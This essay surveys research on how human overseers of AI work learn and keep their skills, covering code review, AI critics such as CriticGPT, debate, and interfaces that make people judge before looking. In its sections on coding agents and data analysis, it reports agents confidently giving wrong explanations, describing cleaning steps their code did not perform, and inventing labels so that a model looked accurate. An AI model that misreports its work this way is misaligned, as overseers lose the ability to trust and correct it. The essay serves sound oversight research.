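Tutors can learn the subject they teach. In *Understanding Tutor Learning*, a 2007 review of research on students who tutor other students, Roscoe and Chi put the average benefit to the tutor at roughly 0.35 standard deviations. Most of the studies compared tutors with students who read a text or attended ordinary lessons. The benefit appeared in college students and young children, and in subjects from reading to science.

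Roscoe and Chi call this gain modest and trace it to how tutors behave. Some tutors check their own understanding, connect ideas and repair gaps as they explain, which Roscoe and Chi call knowledge-building. But even trained tutors mostly engage in knowledge-telling, reciting what they already know. *Tutor learning* likewise found that untrained tutors learned most when they noticed and repaired their own misunderstandings.

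The teachers in the LearnLM trial may not have learned much mathematics or practised much explanation while supervising, because the AI wrote the explanations. They may instead have learned something about teaching from good examples. A senior overseer who has to explain to a trainee why a clause fails has a better chance of learning, particularly if the trainee asks awkward questions.

People can also learn by teaching a computer. Roscoe and Chi describe a program, Betty, that students taught about river ecology. If their teaching was wrong or incomplete, Betty could not answer quiz questions correctly, and the students had to find out why. They ended up with more integrated knowledge of the material than students who used the same system without the teaching role.

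An oversight pipeline could borrow this idea. An overseer who corrects an AI system's contract could write down the rule behind the correction, see how the system applies it to five other contracts, and revise the rule. For example, a rule to delete every renewal clause would damage a contract in which the buyer wanted automatic renewal. If the overseer could recognise a bad result, they would get feedback on the rule as well as the correction.

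### When expert feedback helps

Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis covered 607 effects from research that compared people who received feedback with people who did not. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases.

Their explanation is that feedback tends to help when it keeps people's attention on the task, for instance by giving the correct solution or showing how their results have changed since earlier attempts. It helps less, and can do harm, when it makes them think about themselves. A reviewer who hears that they are the weakest on the team may worry about their job while reviewing the next contract. Praise can have a similar effect, because it also directs attention to the person.

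The meta-analysis mostly concerns performance, which can differ from lasting learning. A trainee who gets an expert's correction after every item may do well by relying on those corrections, then struggle when they stop. Too little feedback can also be a problem, as it was for the crowd workers who judged photographed meals.

An AI tutor can sometimes take the expert's place. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomised trials with 281 medical students with no surgical experience, who learned with an AI tutor, a human expert or neither. One trial, with 124 students, found no significant difference between the AI tutor and the human one. Another, with 70, found that students performed better with the AI tutor. Both trials used a standard rating scale for surgical skill, so there was wide agreement about what good work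 looks like.

Many oversight jobs have no such scale, and experts may disagree, as they did about AI answers on mental health. Having two experts independently give feedback on some items would at least reveal any disagreement. A mentor could then present a disputed verdict as an opinion instead of a correction.

### What an overseer's mentor should do

A mentor, human or AI, should see the overseer's verdict and reasons before offering help. Otherwise the mentor can't tell whether an overseer skipped a contract's renewal clause or misread it. The mentor can then ask a question, wait, and give a more specific hint only if the overseer is still stuck. After the attempt, the overseer needs to know the right verdict, the reason for it, and the sign that would have revealed the fault. It is best not to comment on the overseer's general ability.

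The Khanmigo trial suggests that mentors should not wait for overseers to ask for help. Mentors who step in after a known mistake would reach overseers who did not realise they had made one. However, a mentor who turns every slip into a lesson will exasperate busy professionals, much as LearnLM's persistent questions exasperated pupils. Mentors should probably choose a few instructive mistakes each day and let the overseer fix the rest quickly.

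The mentor should withdraw help separately for each skill, because expertise is uneven. A reviewer who now spots conflicting deadlines alone may still need prompts about liability. Some weeks later, the mentor should check both skills without hints and bring the help back if the reviewer has started missing things. Experienced overseers could do some of the mentoring themselves, and might learn from it if they have to explain their reasoning rather than just give verdicts.

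AI mentors are cheap enough to use widely. Tutor CoPilot, for example, cost about $20 per tutor per year. But the AI tutors in these trials were given a lot of support. LearnLM was given the correct answer to each question and the misconception behind the pupil's mistake. Teachers provided input for GPT Tutor, and the physics tutor was given the lecturer's notes.

An employer can give an AI mentor similar material for old contracts in which experts have already found the faults, or for contracts with planted faults. A new contract has no answer key, so the mentor might miss the same fault as the AI that drafted it, especially if both use the same underlying model. Its hints could then mislead the reviewer. AI mentors are therefore better suited to practice on settled cases, which would leave human experts more time for new and disputed ones.

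## Code review as training for reviewers

Many software teams already use code review, in which developers check a colleague's code before it goes into use and explain what is wrong with it. Code review is the established job most like overseeing AI. Reviewers see far more of their company's code than they would by only writing their own, but the main studies counted what reviewers had seen and did not test whether they got better at finding faults. AI may also be making review less instructive. In a 2026 survey, half of the developers agreed that review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed.

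### One change from submission to approval

Suppose a website sells concert tickets, and the company that handles its payments sometimes fails to reply. A developer writes 24 lines of code that send the payment again if no reply arrives within ten seconds. The developer submits them as a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code. A reviewer sees the old and new versions side by side, comments on particular lines, and approves the change once the developer has dealt with the comments.

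Suppose a reviewer who has never worked on payments reads a change that makes a site retry a payment when it gets no reply. Reading the change teaches them how the site takes money. They ask the author what happens if the first payment went through and only the reply got lost. The author realises that the customer would pay twice, and attaches the same reference number to both attempts so that the payment company can recognise a repeat. The reviewer has now found a fault, explained it and seen it repaired, and can look for the same fault elsewhere.

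A month after the reviewer approves the change, the site's accounts don't add up. The new code builds each reference number from the customer's name and the price, so when a customer bought a second ticket at the same price, the payment company treated the payment as a duplicate and charged nothing. This would probably be the reviewer's most valuable lesson, because they read the faulty line and missed the problem. But another developer may fix it without telling them.

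*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes much the same steps at Google, where the process ends with approval. Among the nine million changes studied, the median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer. Most changes received no comment beyond the approval, so conversations like the one about the lost reply were the exception. When the researchers surveyed 44 developers about a recent change, only two said the comments had found a bug.

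Even so, reviewers have a better chance to learn than people who only rate answers, because an author who knows the code can reply to their objections.

### What review teaches on human teams

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. All but one of the interviewees gave learning as a reason for review, and they thought both authors and reviewers learned from it. One tester read reviews to find out which parts of the system a new feature would involve.

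The programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for review, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those concerned simple logic errors. Another 29% suggested improvements such as clearer wording or the removal of unused code. Reviewers said the hardest part was understanding the change, especially why the author had made it. Some admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in code they didn't know. Ordinary review therefore seems to give people little practice at finding deep defects.

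Rigby and Bird tried to measure how review spreads knowledge, and Sadowski and colleagues later built on their work. Rigby and Bird counted the files each developer had changed and the files each had changed or reviewed. On Google's Chrome browser, the median developer had changed 24 files and had changed or reviewed 43. On three Microsoft products, reviewing at least doubled the number of files the median developer had seen.

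Sadowski and colleagues found that developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer. They suggest that reviewers have fewer questions as developers get to know the code, which would mean that the teaching works. But comments could also decline because reviewers trust senior colleagues and ask less of them, or because weaker developers leave.

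A count of files measures what people have been shown. It rises even when a reviewer approves a file after a glance. By this measure, the reviewer of the ticket site would know the line whose fault they missed. Knowing a file probably helps people judge later changes to it. In the survey by Bacchelli and Bird, 82% of programmers said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, and the main difference they described was greater depth.

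But an overseer often has to find faults in something new, and none of these counts measures that skill. Experiments on student peer review come closer, because they tested what reviewers could later write themselves. A software company could run a similar test by randomly assigning some new employees to extra reviewing for three months, then asking all the new employees to find bugs in code none of them had seen.

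### When an AI writes the code

A developer who has an AI agent write a change usually still submits it as the author, but may not understand it well. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced, who regularly used coding agents. One spent quite a while working out how the agent's code worked in order to make a very small change, such as to a font size.

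If such a developer submitted the ticket-site change, the reviewer's question about lost replies might go straight to the agent. The agent would answer at once, but perhaps wrongly. One interviewee estimated that an agent's explanation of why it had done something was wrong 10% of the time, and said it always sounded confident. The agent might reply that the payment company ignores repeated payments. A reviewer who believed this would approve a bad change and learn something false about payments.

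Comments also do less good when the author is an AI. A person who forgot about lost replies will probably remember them next time, while an agent may repeat the mistake unless someone adds a rule to its instructions. One interviewee kept improving a file of such instructions and considered it the team's most important asset. Writing the rule may also teach the reviewer something, as teaching the Betty program did for students. But developers felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, since the agent might have changed something else.

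Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers coped by taking shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it, or treated passing tests as proof that it was correct. They also skimmed, and they tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". On a human team, reviewers have the most to ask about and learn when the code is unfamiliar.

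The same developers put considerable effort into planning before the agent started. They discussed designs with it, split the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the most important lines themselves. This probably maintains their design skills better than their debugging skills. Debugging was also the weak point of people who learned with AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The interviews took place in mid-2025 with heavy users of agents, most of them at one company, and did not test anyone's skill.

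A much larger study suggests that reviewers are noticing these changes. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those surveyed, 322 answered the questions below about how review had changed since AI began writing code.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
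|---|---|---|
| My reviews now focus more on higher-level concerns, such as design | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Review is now less valuable for learning new coding approaches | 50% | 28% |
| Authors discuss design with me in advance less than they used to | 44% | 20% |
| Authors take my comments less personally | 31% | 12% |

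More attention to design could help reviewers learn more from review, if they have time for it. But developers also reported more and larger pull requests, careless authors, and tiredness that led them to review superficially or not at all. At Google in 2016, the median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing about four changes, or very roughly 40 minutes on each. If AI doubled the number of changes without adding review hours, that would fall to about 20 minutes.

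The survey measured opinions, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. Some respondents may find review less useful for learning because they now ask an AI about new techniques. Agreement with that statement therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are learning less overall.

Telling reviewers to be careful with AI code may not help much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which researchers told reviewers that an AI had written some of the code, although people had written all of it. Reviewers looked longer at the supposed AI code when it was long or complex, but their eye movements gave no sign that they read it more thoroughly. Seeing the prompt that had supposedly produced the code did help them check whether it matched the request.

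### What people miss when they check AI work alone

An experiment from October 2026 looked more closely at which faults people overlook. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists a data-analysis task to do with an AI agent. The participants then had half an hour to edit a plan and critique a finished analysis without AI. The researchers presented both as an agent's work, after planting faults in them. The analysis covered which employees used Copilot, an AI assistant, and whether its users spent more time in meetings or on email.

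The table shows how many of the 20 people caught each fault. The last three faults were only in the finished analysis.

| Planted fault | In the plan | In the analysis | In either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out people who never used Copilot | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Measured use in only one way | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Compared departments but not levels of seniority | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Drew conclusions from any correlation above 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
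| Chose a poor type of chart for managers | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Scaled a chart so that tiny differences looked large | – | 3 | 3 |
| Described a data-cleaning step that the code did not perform | – | 0 | 0 |
| Never said that the analysis had found almost no relationship | – | 0 | 0 |

People could notice the first five faults by reading what the plan or analysis proposed, but to catch the last three they had to compare the text or chart with the code or the numbers. The totals exaggerate this difference, because people had two chances to catch the first five. In the finished analysis alone, an average of 5.6 people caught each of the first five faults, compared with an average of one for the last three. Nobody caught two of the faults, which is still a warning for anyone who relies on an agent's summary of its own work.

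A similar fault appeared in the task people did with the agent, which was to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so the agent tended to invent this information from measures such as working hours and then "predict" it from the same measures. The model looked very accurate but had only recovered the agent's own rule. Of the 15 people who ended up with a working model, 11 did not notice that theirs had this fault, including four with relevant expertise.

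People who stayed more involved in the task understood their finished analysis better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of it. The correlation may be partly because people who already understood the subject found it easier to take part. Expertise did not protect people who let the agent do everything, and three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. Asking questions did not guarantee learning either. One designer spent the session asking about statistical concepts but could not recall the details afterwards.

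Ma and colleagues also compared how involved people said they usually were with how involved they were during the task. Seven of the 12 people without relevant expertise had overstated their involvement and none had understated it, although they may behave differently in familiar work. An employer should therefore be cautious about relying on what overseers say about how closely they check. The study was small and measured what people caught and understood on one day. It did not test whether critiquing one analysis made people better at critiquing the next.

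### When an AI reviews the code

Many teams now have AI review code as well as write it. An AI reviewer can deal with untidy code and simple slips, which would leave people more time for problems that require an understanding of the system. Some developers Newman and colleagues interviewed hoped for this or had already experienced it. But in the survey, people who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Perhaps those with the heaviest workloads were the most likely to use it.

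An AI review can also narrow what people look at. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code either alone or starting from a review that seemed to come from ChatGPT. When they started from a review, they saved no time and kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. They also concentrated on the places it had marked, possibly at the expense of the rest of the code.

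This matters most if people and AI notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 179 pull requests and found that ChatGPT raised only 10% of the improvements human reviewers had suggested. About 40% of its additional points were meaningful. Both studies of ChatGPT probably understate what current models can find. Better models would make it safer to rely on the marked places, but would also give reviewers less reason to search elsewhere.

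Researchers know less about what happens to discussion between people. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that if developers talk to an AI about a change, junior staff lose the informal advice that seniors give in review comments. It proposes tools that prompt people to talk to each other, but has not tested them. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after an AI reviewer was introduced, a drop that could be due to chance. People were already writing so few comments that there was little discussion to lose. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that bot comments can make it look as if people are reviewing more than they are, so teams measuring these effects should count human and machine comments separately.

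An AI reviewer can also change who contributes. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in 2025. Pull requests rose sharply at first. Later, people submitted fewer, while automated accounts continued to submit more. Reviews became faster for people's changes and slower for automated ones.

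Most of those automated accounts followed fixed rules, so the results are weak evidence about code written by AI agents. Xu and colleagues also did not measure learning. But if people submit less and bots submit more, a project's reviewers will spend less of their time with contributors who can answer questions and learn from the replies.

### What AI oversight can copy from code review

The small size of each change is worth copying. Sadowski and colleagues cite research in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes got larger. An AI system can produce a thousand lines of code or a forty-page contract at once, but an employer can have it deliver the work in parts a person can follow.

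Someone other than the AI should also be able to answer the overseer's questions. The person who requested the work could check it first, attach the prompt and explain the main choices. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues rated this kind of checking before submission among the most helpful strategies. The check would also mean that fewer careless drafts reach the overseer.

Overseers should attach each objection to a specific passage, give the reason and look at the repair. The evidence on critique suggests that people learn from it by explaining and repairing faults. Doing this for every small mistake would take too long, so an overseer might do it only for faults that could recur, and turn each explanation into a rule for the AI.

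Teams at Google add new members as code reviewers, but someone responsible for the code must still approve the change. This would work in other fields too. A trainee lawyer could comment on an AI-drafted contract before a senior lawyer approves it, then read the senior lawyer's comments. The trainee would get practice on real work without the client having to depend on the trainee's judgment.

Approvals without comment are poor examples to learn from, because nobody can tell whether the reviewer found no fault or did not look. Employers should also tell reviewers what later went wrong with the changes they approved, which ordinary review often fails to do. Review tools already record who approved each change, so this need not take much work. On the ticket site, whoever fixed the missing charges could send the faulty line to the person who had approved it.

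## AI critiques, explanations and debates as help for the judge

An AI reviewer can help a person find more faults today without making them any better at finding faults alone. Any AI help for overseers should therefore be tested both for whether it improves their judgment now and for whether it leaves them more skilled afterwards. Research on scalable oversight has concentrated on the immediate improvement. Critiques, chat and debate all improved people's judgments in some experiments, but researchers rarely checked how well the judges did later without that help. In the experiments that did check, which asked about food and exercise, people learned little when an AI gave them an answer with reasons. They learned more when they had to work out the answer from the reasons, or saw why a tempting answer was wrong.

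### Critiques written by a model

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to find faults in short summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One summary, for example, placed a story in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. The researchers asked people to list as many faults as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques by the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

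People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more faults. They might have been clicking on suggested faults without judging them, so the researchers also had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without. A rough calculation from the paper's margins of error puts the true gain between 4 and 32 percentage points. The writers considered 71% of the faults listed with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without them, so the extra faults were not mostly invalid.

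But the people with help seem to have searched less for faults themselves. They adopted about as many critiques from the model as people without help wrote, which implies that they wrote only about half as many of their own. They edited 15% of the critiques they adopted. Some of them may have spotted a fault first and adopted the model's critique to save typing. Even so, someone who worked this way for a year would get less practice at putting faults into words.

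Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer programs. The reviewers were contractors who helped train ChatGPT. The median reviewer had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors had hidden subtle bugs in some of the programs. CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught far more of these bugs than the reviewers did. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers without help, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

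Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so their main contribution was to filter CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted a comment or kept it unchanged, and less often added one. Doing this daily might make a person good at dismissing false alarms, but it gives them little reason to search the rest of the program.

Both papers mainly measure the quality of the reviews, and neither tracks whether the reviewers improved. McAleese and colleagues write that models will keep getting more intelligent and people will not. However, their explanation of the reviewers' poor results leaves room for training. They mainly blame reviews that were too short, followed by gaps in knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, which reviewers can learn.

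### Questioning an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which people could ask an AI assistant anything before choosing an answer. The assistant knew a lot but was often wrong. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. Another group answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question.

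| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

These figures come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out two others who had done far better alone than the rest, because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. Help also raised participants' average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, taking them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

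People in this experiment saw the correct answer after every question, which gave them 100 rounds of outcome feedback. Between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, their accuracy rose by an average of 0.7%, and only five of the eight improved. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a true gain of five or six points. The questions were so varied that Bowman and colleagues did not expect the answers to teach anyone the subjects.

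People's notes suggest that they still learned how to handle the assistant. They came to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. Some of this knowledge goes out of date. For example, distrusting a model's arithmetic is of little use once a newer model can do arithmetic correctly.

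The experiment cannot show whether people got better at answering unassisted. Everyone answered the assisted questions first, so the unassisted scores already include anything they had learned. An unassisted test at the start would have provided a baseline.

Clever questioning may also contribute little to the gain from the assistant. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the data and finds that, on the exam questions, people were right less often when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant. Some of them may have simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. People probably also asked more about the questions they found hardest, which would produce the same pattern. But if deferring to the model in this way explains much of the gain, the benefit will shrink as models come to know everything their overseers know.

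### Judging debates

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested both, with either people or AI models arguing. The table shows how often the human judges chose the right answer.

| Who argued | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
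| AI models | 78% | 80% |

Debate helped judges when the debaters were human. Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time, and an equally informed opponent made it harder for them to do so. AI debaters engaged poorly with each other's points, and debate between them did not help judges. The single AI adviser did fairly well only because 2023 models argued badly for wrong answers.

That protection disappears as models improve. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared advisers of different strengths. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias*, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. But McAleese and colleagues cite the paper as finding that, in debates, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

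Debate may also help people who start with strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them assess factual claims about the disease. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Among judges with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose more after hearing the adviser (20.0%) than after a debate (9.9%).

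All these figures describe judges who have the arguments in front of them. If a judge's accuracy rises over a month, the debaters may have improved while the judge stayed the same. Judges differed greatly in the 2023 experiment. The better half were right in at least 90% of the debates between people, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates. Talent, practice and luck could all have contributed. To learn whether judging debates trains people, researchers would have to retest the judges on new debates of the same quality, and also on questions without a debate.

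A judge's own knowledge seems to matter even when an AI supplies the arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. People with little confidence in their own answer were as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. People who were already confident of the right answer were harder to persuade of a falsehood. But 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so overseers would have to know more, and telling them to trust themselves more would not help.

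### When the judge already knows the AI's answer

In many experiments on debate, the judge does not know which answer the AI would have given if simply asked. Overseers usually do know, because they are checking the AI's output. They may then show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of this problem, in which people knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

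In the first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People were right 55% of the time before chatting with a model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answers.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer despite the model's original mistake. In 40 of these, people had noticed that the model contradicted itself or had pieced the answer together from several questions. In another 20, the model had switched to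 arguing for the right answer.

The second study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The list made no significant difference. Freelancers who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it answered 74%.

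After doing their research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any part of the answer. For example, an AI's translation might depend on five claims about Lojban grammar, of which four are true. Someone who checks only those four would become more certain of a wrong translation. The freelancers who could earn $15 for each correct answer showed the same bias.

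Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to prove much, but its results fit the idea that seeing the AI's answer moves people's scores towards the AI's, including the scores of people who could have done better. The 48 questions would also have allowed a comparison of early and late answers, but the paper's main analyses compare only the groups.

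### Which explanations people learn from

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, gave people AI help with nutrition questions and then tested them without it. Each question showed two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. The answer depended on a single fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three different questions, one before any help, one with help and one afterwards without it. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right, although participants were told it was right only most of the time.

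The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different form of help. The table shows people's improvement as a fraction of the most they could have improved, so someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.50. The last column gives the same people's scores on facts for which they got no AI help and learned only whether their answer was right.

| Form of AI help | Gain with help | Gain later, alone | Gain later after "right" or "wrong" only |
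|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms improved people's answers at the time, but people learned only from the explanation without a recommendation. A repeat of the experiment gave the same result. To use the fact about avocados, people had to find the avocado and draw the conclusion themselves. When the AI also named the meal, they could skip that step.

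The researchers were surprised that judging first failed, and another result from the same experiment makes the failure more surprising. On some questions, people chose a meal and then learned whether they were right, with an explanation. They gained 0.35 on those facts. When the AI responded to their choice instead, they gained only 0.12, even though the AI was always right and so gave them nearly the same information. Perhaps people treat a correction as a fact to remember and an AI's view as a suggestion they can accept or decline. If so, an overseer who sees that an AI disagrees has not received outcome feedback, even when the AI is correct.

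A design flaw could have inflated the result for explanations alone, because arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation in that condition but to the recommended meal in the others. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from explanations alone (0.39) than people who do not (0.26).

An overseer's tool could imitate this form of help by supplying relevant facts without a verdict. For the payment code on the ticket site, it could state that the payment company ignores any payment whose reference number it has seen before. The reviewer would then have to notice that two tickets can share a reference number. This would be hard to do for every fault, since many explanations reveal the answer.

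An AI can also teach while naming its choice, if it explains how that choice differs from the one the person would probably have made. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 628 people picked the best of seven exercises for fictional clients. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without a simulated AI, then five more alone. The researchers predicted people's likely mistakes with a simple model fitted to other people's unaided choices. The scores below account for how well each person did at the start.

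| Help during the 14 questions | Score on the last five, alone |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's choice, with the reasons for it | 39% |
| AI's choice, compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| Own choice first, then a comparison with the AI's | 43% |
| AI's choice, compared with one that many people would make | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the comparison with a popular choice than from ordinary reasons, but the gap was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. People who judged first fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. The comparisons with the group that had no AI deserve some caution, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups with AI help.

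Learning did not protect people from the AI's errors. The simulated AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions, and people followed its bad advice 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. On these questions, the groups with AI answered only 14% correctly overall, compared with 29% for people without AI. The test was harsh because whenever the AI was wrong, the popular alternative it displayed was also wrong. Still, an interface can improve people's later skill while making some of their current judgments worse.

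### Making people think before they look

Designers can also make it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who had to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. Some people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time.

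| Help | Found the right ingredient, all questions | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion with an explanation, at once | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing devices | 57% | 27% |

The three devices more than tripled accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. The devices did not differ significantly, so making people wait may improve immediate accuracy as much as making them commit to an answer, though the experiment did not test learning.

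People who avoided the AI's mistakes tended to like and trust the system less. This has given forcing devices a reputation for being unpopular, but the differences between the groups were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing devices as more complex (2.95 against 2.64) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though the second difference could be due to chance.

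The dislike was clearer in the exercise experiment. People who chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less free than people who saw the same kind of comparison before choosing. But how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

The exercise experiment also casts doubt on the main benefit of judging first, because people who had chosen first still followed the AI's wrong advice 59% of the time, about as often as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive than a general one. If so, people would learn more from a contrasting critique when it is right, but would also be more likely to be misled when it is wrong.

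When overseers judge before seeing the AI's help, each first answer also provides a small sample of their unaided skill. An overseer who expects help may not try very hard, and the answer would then understate their skill. In the nutrition experiment, people did not know which questions would come with advice, and their first answers on those questions were about as good as their answers on questions without advice.

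### One exercise plan through three interfaces

Suppose an AI system writes exercise plans for a health centre, and an overseer approves them with help from a second AI, the critic. One plan is for Natalie, a fictional client from the exercise experiment. She is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The first AI recommends resistance training, while the critic favours pilates.

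In the simplest interface, the critic tells the overseer to reject the plan and choose pilates, without giving reasons. The overseer can agree in two seconds. At most they learn that pilates suits Natalie, which doesn't help them with another client who wants to lose weight. To check the verdict, they would have to do the whole assessment themselves.

A second interface adds a critique explaining that pilates is gentle, builds strength, improves flexibility and usually takes place indoors in a group. This is all true, and the overseer may agree with it, but resistance training also builds strength and can take place indoors. An overseer who would have approved the plan is left to work out that flexibility makes the difference, and the interface doesn't require them to do so.

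With the third interface, the overseer first sees only the plan, approves it, and explains that resistance training builds muscle. The critic then grants that resistance training may build more muscle than pilates, but adds that it does less for flexibility, Natalie's other goal. The overseer can now see that they checked only one goal, and can apply that lesson to the next client, whatever the exercise.

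Now suppose the critic is wrong, because Natalie's file mentions that she already does pilates twice a week. An overseer who sees only the verdict will probably reject a good plan. An overseer who judged the plan before seeing the verdict may have read the file and written that Natalie needs something to add to her pilates. This overseer has a specific reason to resist the critic, but the exercise experiment suggests that many people would give in anyway. It would help if the critic had to answer the overseer's stated reason, and if an expert settled some of the disagreements and told the overseer the result.

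The third interface is slower, and no study has compared the three interfaces among overseers. The closest evidence comes from the exercise experiment. People who judged first and then saw a contrast learned clearly more than people without AI, but it is unclear whether they learned more than people who saw a one-sided explanation. The case for the third interface therefore depends partly on older research about recall and feedback.

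### After the session

The experiments on nutrition and exercise tested people within minutes of helping them. In the nutrition experiments, paid participants typically finished the whole study in six minutes. Neither paper measured how long the gains lasted.

The participants were also beginners, and learning one fact about avocados can noticeably improve a beginner's score. An experienced dietitian already knows the common mistakes, so explanations that contrast an answer with those mistakes would waste their time, as research on expertise reversal would predict. An AI critic for experts would need to learn which mistakes each expert tends to make. Buçinca and colleagues proposed such personal models but did not build one.

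The learning tests measured whether people could choose a meal or an exercise themselves. They did not test whether people had become better at noticing a bad recommendation. OpenAI had most of the materials for such a test in 2024: experienced reviewers, programs with planted bugs and a written description of each bug. It could have given a random half of the reviewers CriticGPT for a month, then taken it away and counted the bugs each half found.

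## Test items with known answers

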